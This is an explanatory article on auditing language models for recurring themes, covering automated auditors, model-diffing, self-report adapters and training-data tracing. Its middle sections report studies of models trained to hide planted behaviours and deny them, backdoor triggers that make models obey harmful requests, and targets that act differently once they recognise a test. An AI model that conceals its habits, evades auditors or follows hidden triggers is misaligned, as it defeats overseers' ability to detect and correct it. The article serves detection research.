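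A Petri audit starts with a seed, a short description of a scenario. An auditor model uses the seed to invent a user, write a system prompt and talk to the target, the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each behaviour in a list and cites the messages that support each score. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, version 3 has more than 170 seeds and 38 behaviours, and limits conversations to 30 turns by default.

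The built-in behaviours Meridian Labs lists as examples don't include recurring themes, but users can add their own seeds and scoring rules. A seed might tell the auditor to ask for help with a payroll problem and never mention water or travel. Another Meridian Labs tool, *Petri Bloom*, generates scenarios from a description of one behaviour. This is convenient for a theme someone has already named, but because the description includes the theme, the scenarios may well include it too, for example by giving the user a boat when the theme is the sea.

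Petri's auditor can also go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the target has no memory of the abandoned attempt, while the auditor remembers all of it. Going back helps the auditor find out what provokes a behaviour, but it can distort a measured rate because the auditor can keep trying until the sea comes up and then report that it did. Users can switch off the ability to go back.

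In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well automated auditing finds habits that researchers have planted. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An investigator model examined each one and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. It did slightly worse (30.9%) with summaries of conversations from the first version of Petri, because Petri's default seeds mostly covered high-stakes sabotage.

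The best results came from having a helper model write many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 58% when the target continued these as plain text, without the chat format. Most of the improvement came from targets that learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gains were modest for targets that learned from example conversations, which is closer to how a persona model picks up a verbal habit. Even so, ordinary chat reliably exposed flattery and self-promotion, because the targets with these habits showed them in everyday answers. A fixation on goblins should be at least as easy to find, provided it isn't too rare.

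### Themes that the test adds or misses

The simulated user is a language model with habits of its own. If it introduces itself as Elena Vasquez, the target will use the name too. The test materials can also plant a word by accident. All 32 of RoleFUZZER's starting scenes for the villain gave the player the safeword "lantern", so a count of lanterns in those conversations would be weak evidence of the models' own habits. Finding where a word first appears in each transcript catches the obvious cases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes auditors that similarly fell into unrealistic patterns. Its developers rewrote the seeds with more specific and varied names and places.

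Using several simulators helps only if they have different tendencies. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. All six shared 58% of the variation in their errors, so their agreement did not mean that they were right. But about two thirds of this shared error was the same for every country, so it disappeared when Zerhoudi compared countries.

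If the same holds for simulated chat users, comparing two personas is safer than measuring one, but the auditor should calculate both the difference between the rates and their ratio, the lift. Suppose the simulator's tendency to bring up boats adds two percentage points to both rates, raising them from 3% and 0.3% to 5% and 2.3%. The difference is still 2.7 points, but the lift falls from 10 to 2.2.

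Simulated users are also too nice. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than real users did. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, attribute such behaviour to training that makes models cooperative, even when they are instructed to play a user. A simulated user might compliment the bookkeeping assistant on its sailing metaphors and get more of them, whereas a real user would end the chat or tell it to stop. Testing with simulated users would also miss any theme that the assistant raises mainly with angry people.

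The judge may overlook tides and anchors if its instructions mention only the word "sea", and it may count "cash flow" if they ask for anything nautical. In RoleFUZZER, the judge gave the same score as a human reader 76% of the time, about as often as two human readers agreed with each other. Judges from different developers are less likely to miss the same things, and Anthropic used three judges when it tested Petri 2.0. The auditor should also hide the persona's name from the judge, because a judge that can identify the suspected persona may be more likely to find the theme.

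The target may also recognise that it is being tested. A playful persona might then become more serious, which would hide the habits the auditor is looking for. In the Petri 2.0 trials, more natural seeds and a filter for implausible messages reduced signs of such recognition by a median of 47.3% for Claude models. The filter is off by default in version 3.

### The app and the developer interface

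A model can behave differently in an app than through the developer interface, which lets programmers send it prompts directly. In the app, the model receives a hidden system prompt and perhaps saved memories, and the company can replace the model without notice. Through the developer interface, the auditor can usually write the system prompt and choose a dated checkpoint. Brzozowski and Chung could compare nine versions of Claude only because Anthropic still offered the old ones. Kwon and Zou used only open models, to rule out hidden instructions from hosting companies.

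Testing in the app better shows what users experience, while testing through the developer interface better shows whether a habit belongs to the model itself. But if the auditor tests through the developer interface without the persona's system prompt, they may be testing a different character. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to mention goblins only with the Nerdy prompt, a test without that prompt would have found almost none. An auditor with both kinds of access should run the same prompts through both. If the theme appears only in the app, the cause could be the system prompt, the memories or a different version of the model.

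Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* brings testing closer to real use by running a model inside the actual product's software, with the same prompts and tools. But it is meant for coding agents, so anyone auditing a companion character will probably have to do so in the app.

Memory is the easiest problem to avoid when sampling a model from outside. If someone has spent a week asking ChatGPT about goblins, those conversations may influence new ones on the same account. The auditor should open a new account, switch memory off and never mention the theme.

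Silent updates are harder to deal with. If the auditor tests one persona on Monday and another on Thursday, and the company changes the model on Wednesday, any difference in the results could come from the update or the personas. Alternating between the personas, prompt by prompt, means that an update affects both. It also helps to send a small fixed set of prompts every day. A sudden shift in the length or style of the answers is a sign that the company has changed something, and the auditor should then analyse the earlier and later responses separately.

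## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, and asking it about its habits

Sampling shows only the words a model produced. Before producing each word or part of a word (a token), the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant gives "adrift" a probability of 0.2% after "Your invoice is". An auditor would need about 1,500 samples of that sentence to be fairly sure of seeing the word at least once. Anyone who can read the probabilities can find it straight away, but a probability of 0.2% doesn't distinguish it from thousands of other unlikely words.

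The word "adrift" stands out when an auditor compares the fine-tuned model with its base. If its probability was 0.01% in the base model and is 0.2% now, fine-tuning made it 20 times as likely, while the probability of "overdue" may have hardly changed. Sorting words by how much their probabilities changed lets the auditor find a theme without guessing it first.

The "base" here is the model the developer started from, which is often already a chat assistant. If that model already talked about goblins, comparing it with a new persona built on it would not reveal the habit.

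### Exaggerating the difference

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) describes Contrastive Decoding Diffing, a method that generates text from the difference between the two models' predictions. It needs both models' next-token probabilities but not their weights or training data.

Without a chat template, both models receive the same nearly empty opening, which is "The", "In", "A", "It" or nothing at all. With so little to go on, the base has no strong expectation about what comes next, so whatever the fine-tuning taught has the most influence. The program then scores each possible next token:

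**log score = (1 + β) × log(fine-tuned probability) − β × log(base probability)**

A larger β exaggerates the difference more. At the default of 1, the score is the fine-tuned probability squared, divided by the base probability. Suppose that after "The" both models give "company" 30%, while "harbour" gets 4% from the fine-tuned model and 0.2% from the base. "Company" scores 0.3 and "harbour" scores 0.8, so "harbour" is now nearly three times as likely to be chosen as "company". The program picks a token at random in proportion to the scores, adds it to both models' input and repeats this for up to 300 tokens.

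To keep the text readable, the program ignores any token that is less than a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's most likely token. In this example the cut-off is 3%, so "harbour" would have been ignored if its probability had been 2%. Words from a faint theme could repeatedly fall below the cut-off.

Brzozowski and colleagues tested the method on models that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents full of false facts. The test covered five subjects, including cake baking, a drug's approval and Roman concrete, and four models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. For each of the 20 combinations, a language model summarised 50 generated texts, and a separate run of the same model graded the summary from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific planted facts, such as the drug's name and the 12–0 vote in its favour.

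The method's average score was at least 4 in 16 of the 20 combinations. An older method, the Activation Difference Lens, averaged 2.42 and usually found only the general subject, although it uses the models' internal states. Brzozowski and colleagues report that their method did better in 19 combinations, but their table also shows a tie on Roman concrete, so the correct number is at most 18.

The comparison with the base helped most for the largest model. With the vague openings alone, the average grade was 3.71 for a model with 1 billion weights and 1.82 for the one with 32 billion. Adding the comparison raised these grades to 4.31 and 3.49.

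### A character nobody planted

The generated texts also kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She was a baking scientist in the cake texts, a neurologist in the drug texts and a materials engineer in the concrete texts. She wasn't one of the planted facts. The Claude models that wrote the training documents had used the same invented expert for unrelated subjects.

| Subject | Training documents that name her | Generated texts that name her |
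|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in computer code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Vote on abortion in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to the goblin case. Nobody meant to teach the models about Elena Rodriguez, and the method detected the name without a search term. The discovery also led to the study of Elena Vasquez and other recurring names in public chatbots.

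However, the rates in the generated texts are a poor guide to the training data. Rodriguez was about as common in the Kansas documents as in the texts generated after training on them, but three times as common in the concrete documents as in the texts generated after training on those. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that the cake result, which is even stranger, arose because a different version of Claude, or a later step that rewrote the documents, added her to text they did not search, but they could not check this.

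Leaving out the chat template is a drawback for studying a persona model, as it was in Kwon and Zou's experiment. An auditor could instead give both models the persona's system prompt and an ordinary question, then exaggerate the difference between their answers. Researchers at Goodfire have used ordinary user messages in this way to look for rare harmful behaviour.

### Ranking the words that rose

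Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, skip the generation step. They run both models over about 1,000 random web texts and stop at each of the first 30 tokens, which gives 30,000 places to compare predictions. At each place they calculate, for every token in the vocabulary:

**rise = score from the fine-tuned model − score from the base**

These scores, called logits, are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The program lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each place in the text, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. Because the method doesn't need to generate text, a word can rank highly even if the model would almost never write it. The method needs the full scores from both models, and both must divide text into the same tokens.

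The hardest test of planted themes used a model with 70 billion weights. Its makers had given it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to hide them. Random web text alone brought up words related to at least a third of these beliefs. At 12.5% of the places, "chocolate" was among the 100 words that rose most.

That success rate is somewhat generous, since Kocher and colleagues already had a list of the model's beliefs to match the words against. "Chocolate" would be a good clue for anyone, but "population" also ranked highly, and few auditors would work out from it that the model thought answers should give a country's population in brackets.

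The choice of text also affects the results. One planted belief concerned colour words in Spanish, and colours ranked at the top only when the researchers used multilingual text. An auditor checking for nautical metaphors in tax advice should therefore include some tax advice in the text.

Kocher and colleagues also tried the mathematical persona from *Open Character Training*. Nearly all of its top 50 tokens were about mathematics, in several languages. This is accurate but not very useful, because mathematics is already in the persona's brief. If that persona also had a fixation on rivers, words about rivers might rank far below the mathematical ones. Using another mathematical persona as the base would cancel much of the shared vocabulary. Another option is to group words that rise in the same places. In a model trained on both cake baking and code comments, this put cake words in one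 group and programming words in another. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

### Reading the changed weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights themselves, so they need a full copy of both models. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. Subtracting the base's matrix from the fine-tuned one leaves the change, which a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits into separate directions:

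**change in weights = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …**

Each σ (sigma) is the size of one part of the change, with the largest first. The matching *u* is the direction in which that part pushes the model's internal state. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They then run conversations through the model and measure how closely its internal state lines up with each direction. Reading the conversations with the strongest positive or negative alignment can show what the direction responds to.

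Zhong and Raghunathan's planted tests used the directions to flag conversations that fell outside the range seen in ordinary chat. In nine kinds of test, models had learned to obey harmful requests that contained a secret trigger. The method flagged 93% to 100% of these cases in eight kinds and 66.67% in the ninth, which Zhong and Raghunathan attribute to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary chat. The lower figure appears in the paper's table, but the text gives the 93% to 100% range for all nine. The false positive rate stayed below 1%. For three models that developers had trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter, the method flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about it.

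Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three ordinary released models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.1 described each direction after reading the most extreme of a million conversations. In Qwen, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. The researchers then gave the models 50 prompts for which emoji would be suitable. Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly picked out Qwen as the heaviest emoji user, but the number of directions doesn't measure how often a model uses emoji, since OLMo had fewer than Llama and used emoji about four times as often.

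All three models also had directions related to Midjourney, an image generator. About 0.1% of the examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled from OLMo's published training data concerned Midjourney. But many of the million conversations came from WildChat, which contains many requests for image prompts, so Midjourney was unusually likely to appear among the extremes. The method can find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations it uses, so an auditor looking for a persona's fixation should include plenty of that persona's own replies.

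### Asking the model about itself

An auditor could also ask a model whether it has any odd habits, but models are usually bad at answering. When researchers questioned the model with 52 planted beliefs, it reported two of them.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own habits better. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known habit, and trained a single adapter to make every copy describe its own. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model without changing its original weights. They then attached the adapter to other fine-tuned versions of the same model. Using the adapter on a new version requires that version's weights but not its training data.

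With the adapter, the model with 52 beliefs revealed 16 of them over 100 questions. On AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, an investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The advantage may be smaller, because the best tool in the original AuditBench study reached 58%.

The main problem is that the adapter also makes models confess to habits they don't have, often habits from the adapter's own training. One copy used in that training brought up tidal pools in any context. If the bookkeeping assistant confessed to a fondness for tidal pools, an auditor who already suspected a nautical theme might take this as confirmation, even though the confession came from the adapter.

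Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a separate adapter for each model under audit, using that model's own training data. They begin by recording the model's internal state as it is about to answer up to 500 of its training prompts, and again for the same number of ordinary prompts. The average difference gives a direction that should represent what the model learned. (Researchers find persona vectors, which represent character traits, in much the same way.)

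The adapter then learns from 37 general questions, such as whether anything is unusual about how the model responds. Each comes with the start of an answer in which the model admits that something is. Training rewards the adapter for keeping the model's internal state close to the learned direction while the model completes the answer. With this reward alone, a model that has learned to switch to French can answer in French instead of mentioning the habit, so training also keeps the answers in coherent English.

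The tests used eight versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had planted behaviours, such as switching to French after a code word or slipping poison into fish recipes, and the eighth was a control. Each model answered 100 questions five times, and a question counted as a hit if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. The average hit rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the older adapter. Allowing five attempts raises the hit rate a lot, since it would be 67% even if each answer had only an independent 20% chance of being right.

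Across all eight models, an automatic judge found that 29% of answers described an invented habit, compared with 59% for the older adapter. When six people checked the judge's labels, the older adapter's rate was still higher, but only 1.3 to 1.7 times as high. Kutsyk and Zieliński say their improvement roughly halves the rate, which is a little optimistic. Even the correct answers often included an invented trigger, such as the claim that the model switches to French when a user greets it in Spanish.

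The adapter could be repeating the training data instead of reporting what the model learned. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters on five checkpoints of the model that switched to French. The data were the same throughout, but the hit rate was at most 8% when the model had barely learned the habit and over 50% once it had learned it well. This is good evidence that the adapter wasn't just repeating the data, at least for this one behaviour.

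A fixation may be harder to detect with this method than a habit with a trigger. One test model had learned to answer questions about numbers with the former German names of cities, and it began to bring up German history more widely. Its internal state showed traces of the German theme even on ordinary prompts, so subtracting the readings from those prompts removed part of the signal. Kutsyk and Zieliński had to take the ordinary-prompt readings from the model before fine-tuning instead. An auditor looking for a fixation should probably do the same, because a fixation by definition shows up in unrelated conversations.

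### Whether planted habits are a fair test

Most of these results come from models that researchers trained to do one odd thing. Kocher and colleagues cite the Activation Difference Lens developers' argument that such narrow training leaves unrealistically clear traces. Mixing in ordinary text weakens the traces, and the Lens did worse as the proportion of ordinary text rose. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Lens at every proportion tested, but even in the most diluted mix, a third of the training data was about cake.

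| Case | Share of training data with the behaviour or subject |
|---|---|
| False facts about cake, at the greatest dilution (Kocher and colleagues) | 33% |
| Switching to French (Kutsyk and Zieliński) | 30% |
| Habits planted to be rare (Shenoy and colleagues) | 6–15% |
| Midjourney in OLMo's data (Zhong and Raghunathan) | about 0.1% |

OpenAI hasn't published the share of its training examples that mentioned goblins, but it was probably much closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. The training methods also differ, since the goblin mentions increased through reinforcement learning and Kutsyk and Zieliński tested only supervised fine-tuning. With mixed commercial data, their average over 500 training examples might reflect the assistant's general style but miss an image that occurs in one example out of 1,000.

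A habit may also predate the fine-tuning that an auditor is studying. When Shenoy and colleagues planted two behaviours after training their adapter, the adapter revealed them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviours were already in the starting model, the figures fell to 8% and 10%.

The planted tests are harder than real cases in one respect. The AuditBench models had learned to deny their behaviour, and many others showed it only after a secret trigger. ChatGPT, by contrast, mentioned goblins without any special prompting.

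Some tests used less artificial models. Brzozowski and colleagues tried their method on a small model fine-tuned on four existing sets of reasoning problems, separately and together. It identified the kind of problem every time, and all four kinds in the mixture, but it often missed that the training answers included written-out reasoning. Kocher and colleagues examined a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its R1 model. The words that had risen most included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". Nobody had planted these for an audit, and they resemble the verbal tics users complain about. Along with Qwen's emoji, they are the best evidence that comparing models can detect habits from ordinary training, but both habits are common and easy to notice in the models' answers.

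Self-reports look much weaker on ordinary models. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that people had shared on Hugging Face. They measured whether each had become safer, riskier or neither on subjects such as fraud and cyberattacks, then tested whether it could report the change. Without an adapter, Qwen models were right 12.9% of the time, well below the 33.3% expected from guessing. With a new adapter, models not used in its training were right 72.6% of the time, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.6%. When the subjects were also new, the figures were 56.3% and 48.4%. Naming an unknown theme should be harder than answering these safety questions, which had only three possible answers.

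A fairer test of all these methods would use habits that developers have already found and traced. OpenAI could compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 and give the results to analysts who had never heard of the goblins. The test would show where "goblin" ranks in the list of differences and how many harmless changes the analysts would have to investigate before reaching it. Outsiders can't run this test because they would need both models' full next-token probabilities. Contrastive Decoding Diffing, for example, doesn't work with a service that returns only the few most likely tokens.

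## Searching the training data for the source of a theme

Comparing two checkpoints can show that fine-tuning made "adrift" more likely, but not which examples caused this. Finding those examples requires a data provenance audit, which means searching the training data and its origins for the source of a behaviour. OpenAI did part of such an audit when it compared its reward signals and searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for creature words.

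A full audit has five steps. The auditor lists the sources of data for each stage of training, searches them for the theme and related themes, and compares the rates with those in ordinary text. In preference data, the auditor also checks whether the preferred responses contain the theme more often than the rejected ones. The last step is to retrain the model without the suspect data and see whether the theme becomes rarer. Retraining is expensive, but the other four steps can only identify possible sources of the theme.

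### Listing and searching the data

The stages of training use vastly different amounts of data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives these totals for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

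Mid-training continues the base model's training on a smaller, more carefully chosen selection of text. Post-training covers supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Post-training data accounts for only about one token in 2,900, so the auditor has to search it separately. Even if it mentioned the sea ten times as often as the rest of the data, the overall rate would be only 0.3% higher.

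The list should also record who or what wrote each example. Developers often use one model's responses to train another, which can pass on the first model's habits, as happened with Claude and Dr. Elena Rodriguez.

Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, a search tool that finds exact matches between a model's response and its full training data. Its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Searching for matches to a typical response takes about 4.5 seconds. The tool shows only the more distinctive matches, with up to ten documents for each. In one demonstration, it matched a line from a Tolkien-style story to fan fiction about hobbits.

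A tool like this works well for a persona that repeats a pet phrase. It is much less useful for the bookkeeping assistant's references to tides and anchors, which may never appear in the same words twice. To find the source of those, a second model has to read a sample of the training examples, just as it would read the assistant's responses. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the response.

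Outsiders can run a full audit only on a fully open model. Researchers at Goodfire needed the preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations to trace unwanted behaviour in OLMo models, according to Ai2 (2026). Outsiders have little of this for a closed product such as ChatGPT, unless some of the data leaks by accident, as it did with AI Dungeon.

### The recurring characters of AI Dungeon

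Latitude built early versions of its game AI Dungeon by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-2 and later GPT-3 on adventure stories. Count Grey, Doctor Kovas and a race of dark elves called the svelk kept appearing in players' unrelated stories and became a running joke.

In May 2021, *AuroraPurgatio* traced the characters to a text file that Latitude had once kept in a public code repository. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, had confirmed on Twitter on 7 December 2019 that the game was trained on this file, and said he should probably move it. He deleted it the next day, but a copy remained in the repository's history.

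The file ran to more than 279,000 lines and came from 93 choose-your-own-adventure stories that Latitude's staff had picked by hand. Aurora searched it and found the recurring characters, as well as a great deal of violent and sexual material, including kinds that Latitude had begun to filter out of the game and ban players for. Aurora wanted to accuse the company of blaming its customers, and chose excerpts that supported the accusation. Raw counts of violent passages also can't show whether these stories were more violent than other adventure fiction.

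A file from 2019 might no longer have affected the game by 2021. To check, Aurora typed the characters' names into the game, which cast them in the same kinds of roles as in the file. The names were useful because they were unusual. A model can learn about dark elves from thousands of books, but it probably learned about the svelk only from these stories.

The check did not rule out that GPT-3 had learned about the svelk in its original training, since Latitude had scraped the stories from the web. Trying the same names on GPT-3 without Latitude's fine-tuning would have tested this. Typing in the names also prompted the model to produce the characters, so the best evidence of a fixation is still that players had been meeting them unasked.

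Latitude later admitted in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that its fine-tuning data had contained unsafe material and that it should have screened the data better. It removed the material and trained a new model, but the game still produced unsafe text. Latitude then found that OpenAI's base model had been trained on unsafe data too. Some players had been banned for content they didn't write.

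The retraining showed that the file was not the only source of the unsafe text. Latitude doesn't report how often the text appeared before and after retraining, so the file could still have been responsible for most of it. The company also doesn't say whether the svelk disappeared, which would have been a clearer test of the file's influence because the base model was a much less likely source for them.

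### Elias and the lighthouse

AI Dungeon's characters were easy to find in its training file. The lighthouse keepers in Hamilton and Mimno's study are harder to trace, because they were rare in the training data but very common in the stories that models wrote.

To get their 20,000 stories, Hamilton and Mimno sent each of five variations on "Write a story" 1,000 times to each of four small models: OLMo 7B Thinking, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The total cost was about $180. Another model extracted the names, settings and professions. The researchers kept words that at least two of the four models used, then used a statistical cut-off to choose the 11 most common. At least one of the 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

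The settings the models used were more alike than the names. Of the three names on the list, Gemini used Elias most, GPT used Mara most and OLMo used Elara most, while Claude rarely used any of them. An auditor who used Claude as the baseline for Gemini would find "Elias" more than 1,000 times as frequent in Gemini's output, but lighthouses less than half as frequent.

Daniel May, a software engineer, had also noticed the pattern. He found that people had not searched Google for "Elias Thorne" until late 2025, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*. The name has since spread to self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites. Recent web text is a poor baseline for this theme because chatbots wrote some of it. Hamilton and Mimno avoided the problem by using 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021.

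Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four model families whose training data is public. The table gives uses per million words. They compare the data with the average for all four models, but the last column here gives the rate in OLMo's own stories, since the other companies' training data may have been quite different.

| Word | Novels | Fiction in OLMo's pre-training data | Fiction in OLMo's post-training data | Stories written by OLMo |
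|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The post-training data is a plausible source for the names. Elias appears there about 20 times as often as in the novels, where Elara is practically absent. Lighthouses are harder to explain, because they are only about twice as common in the post-training fiction as in the novels, yet OLMo mentions them about 190 times as often as that fiction does.

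Hamilton and Mimno also counted the stories at each stage of post-training that contained any of the 11 words.

| Stage | Stories | Stories with any of the words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference training | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The paper reports a total of 3,053 of 78,958 stories, or 3.8%, but its stages add up to 3,010, which fits 3.8% slightly better. Both counts overstate the number of lighthouse stories, because the 11 words include "mayor" and "baker".

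The rising share could mean that the later stages are the source of the theme, or it could reflect the different kinds of requests they contain. One set of examples, built around prompts with several constraints, had the words in 20.4% of its stories. It supplied about 2% of all the stories but 11% of those with any of the words, so it is a sensible place to start reading.

More basically, the average training story may be the wrong comparison. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about cartoons, video games and Japanese media, but the researchers simply asked OLMo for a story. Suppose that only 500 of the 78,958 training stories answered a bare request like that, and that 250 of those, and no others, had a lighthouse. Lighthouses would then appear in about 0.3% of the training stories, but a model that put one in half of its answers to "Write a story" would just be matching the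 rate in its training data for that kind of request. Hamilton and Mimno don't divide the stories by type of request, but they found that the lighthouse stories were concentrated in generic fiction, which fits this explanation.

They suggest instead that training may favour the safest stories, steering models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, but they leave this for future work. They also think all current models probably learned from similar preference data. The models have different favourite names, which is some evidence against that, although small accidents of training could lead each model to end up with a different name from the same pool.

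How often a theme appears in a dataset is weak evidence for or against that dataset being the source. Latitude's file contained a lot of violence, but removing it didn't stop the game from producing more. Lighthouses were rare in OLMo's data, but the data could still be the source, because a few examples can have a large effect if training favours them.

### What the preferred responses have in common

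Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each pair of preferred and rejected responses. The 8.0% for preference training is hard to interpret without the matching figure for rejected responses. If 8% of the rejected stories also contained the words, the labels would do little to make the model use them more, but if only 2% did, the labels would favour the words.

Someone who already suspects a theme can count how often it appears on both sides. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for differences without naming any in advance.

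They first turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe each difference with about four features out of 32. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model checks the description on other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects the raters' choices:

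**probability that raters prefer response A = σ(α + β × feature difference + γ × length difference)**

σ converts any number to a probability, and α is a constant. A positive β means that raters tended to choose the response with more of the feature. Including length is important for an audit of themes because people often prefer longer responses, which also have more room to mention a goblin.

Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those the raters express. If both responses in every pair mention the sea, or neither does, the raters' choices can't show whether they prefer responses that mention it. An auditor can therefore run the first two steps before anyone rates the responses, to find out which habits the ratings could reinforce.

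Across seven datasets, raters often had opposite preferences. Reddit users preferred informality and jokes, while raters in two other datasets marked them down. In votes from LM Arena, formatting such as headings and bold type raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. A developer who mixes datasets could therefore reward a playful style without intending to. Movva and colleagues also relabelled the LM Arena examples that rewarded harmful answers, which improved a safety score by 37% without reducing general performance.

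However, the method would probably miss goblins. It uses only 32 features for a whole dataset, so a goblin metaphor would at best be part of a broader feature, such as playful language. The features also only correlate with the raters' choices. This matters less for predicting a model's habits, because the model learns from the same correlations.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether differences between preferred and rejected responses predict what a model will learn. They grouped similar features from inside the model and measured how much more often each group appeared in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones in Dolci, the data behind OLMo 3. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the data and compared its responses before and after.

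The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed overall. They accounted for 58% of the variation in changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The overall figure is more relevant to a fixation. But the test prompts also came from Dolci, so the predictions might be less accurate for a companion app whose users talk about other things.

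The search also found habits nobody would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same research, describes a group of fan-fiction requests in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The preferred response contained the scene, and the rejected one was a polite refusal. After training, the model wrote such scenes enthusiastically. This shows that the method can find a very specific lesson among about 260,000 pairs, although the scenes aren't a fixation, since users had asked for them.

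Bhalla and colleagues also planted a goblin habit by altering 5% of the examples in both the supervised fine-tuning and the preference data. The model then talked about goblins in about half of its responses to one set of test prompts. Goodfire presents this as proof that its method can both find and fix such a habit. The paper better supports the claim that the method can fix a habit than the claim that it can find one, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and built their goblin detector from examples written for the purpose.

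Several changes to training then reduced the mentions of goblins, including leaving individual goblin-related tokens out of the training. This method worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which have no particular words to remove, and it would probably also work less well for a loosely nautical tone.

### Tracing a response to particular examples

Another approach starts from one response and asks which training examples made it more likely. The most direct answer would come from removing one example, retraining the model and seeing what changed, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

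**influence = (gradient for the response)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the training example)**

A gradient describes how a small change to each weight would alter the model's error on a piece of text. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example should also have made the response more likely. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the error curves as the weights change, and the formula uses it to account for some weight changes mattering more than others. *H* is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out.

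The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of error, which rarely happens with language models. To find out how much this matters, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained each model with and without the sentences that contained a particular property, such as a fact or a point of grammar. They then tested whether three influence methods, given a response that depended on those sentences, could pick them out.

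On average, the examples with high scores were relevant, but they did not always contain the property. For the sentence "Your invoice is adrift", an influence method might pick out other short answers about invoices and miss the sailing stories. Sindlinger and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing sentences that differ only in the property:

**contrast = influence on "Your invoice is adrift" − influence on "Your invoice is overdue"**

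An example about invoices should affect both sentences roughly equally, so most of its influence cancels out. Ordinary keyword search is still worth trying first. In earlier research that Sindlinger and colleagues review, it was better than one influence method at finding documents that state a given fact.

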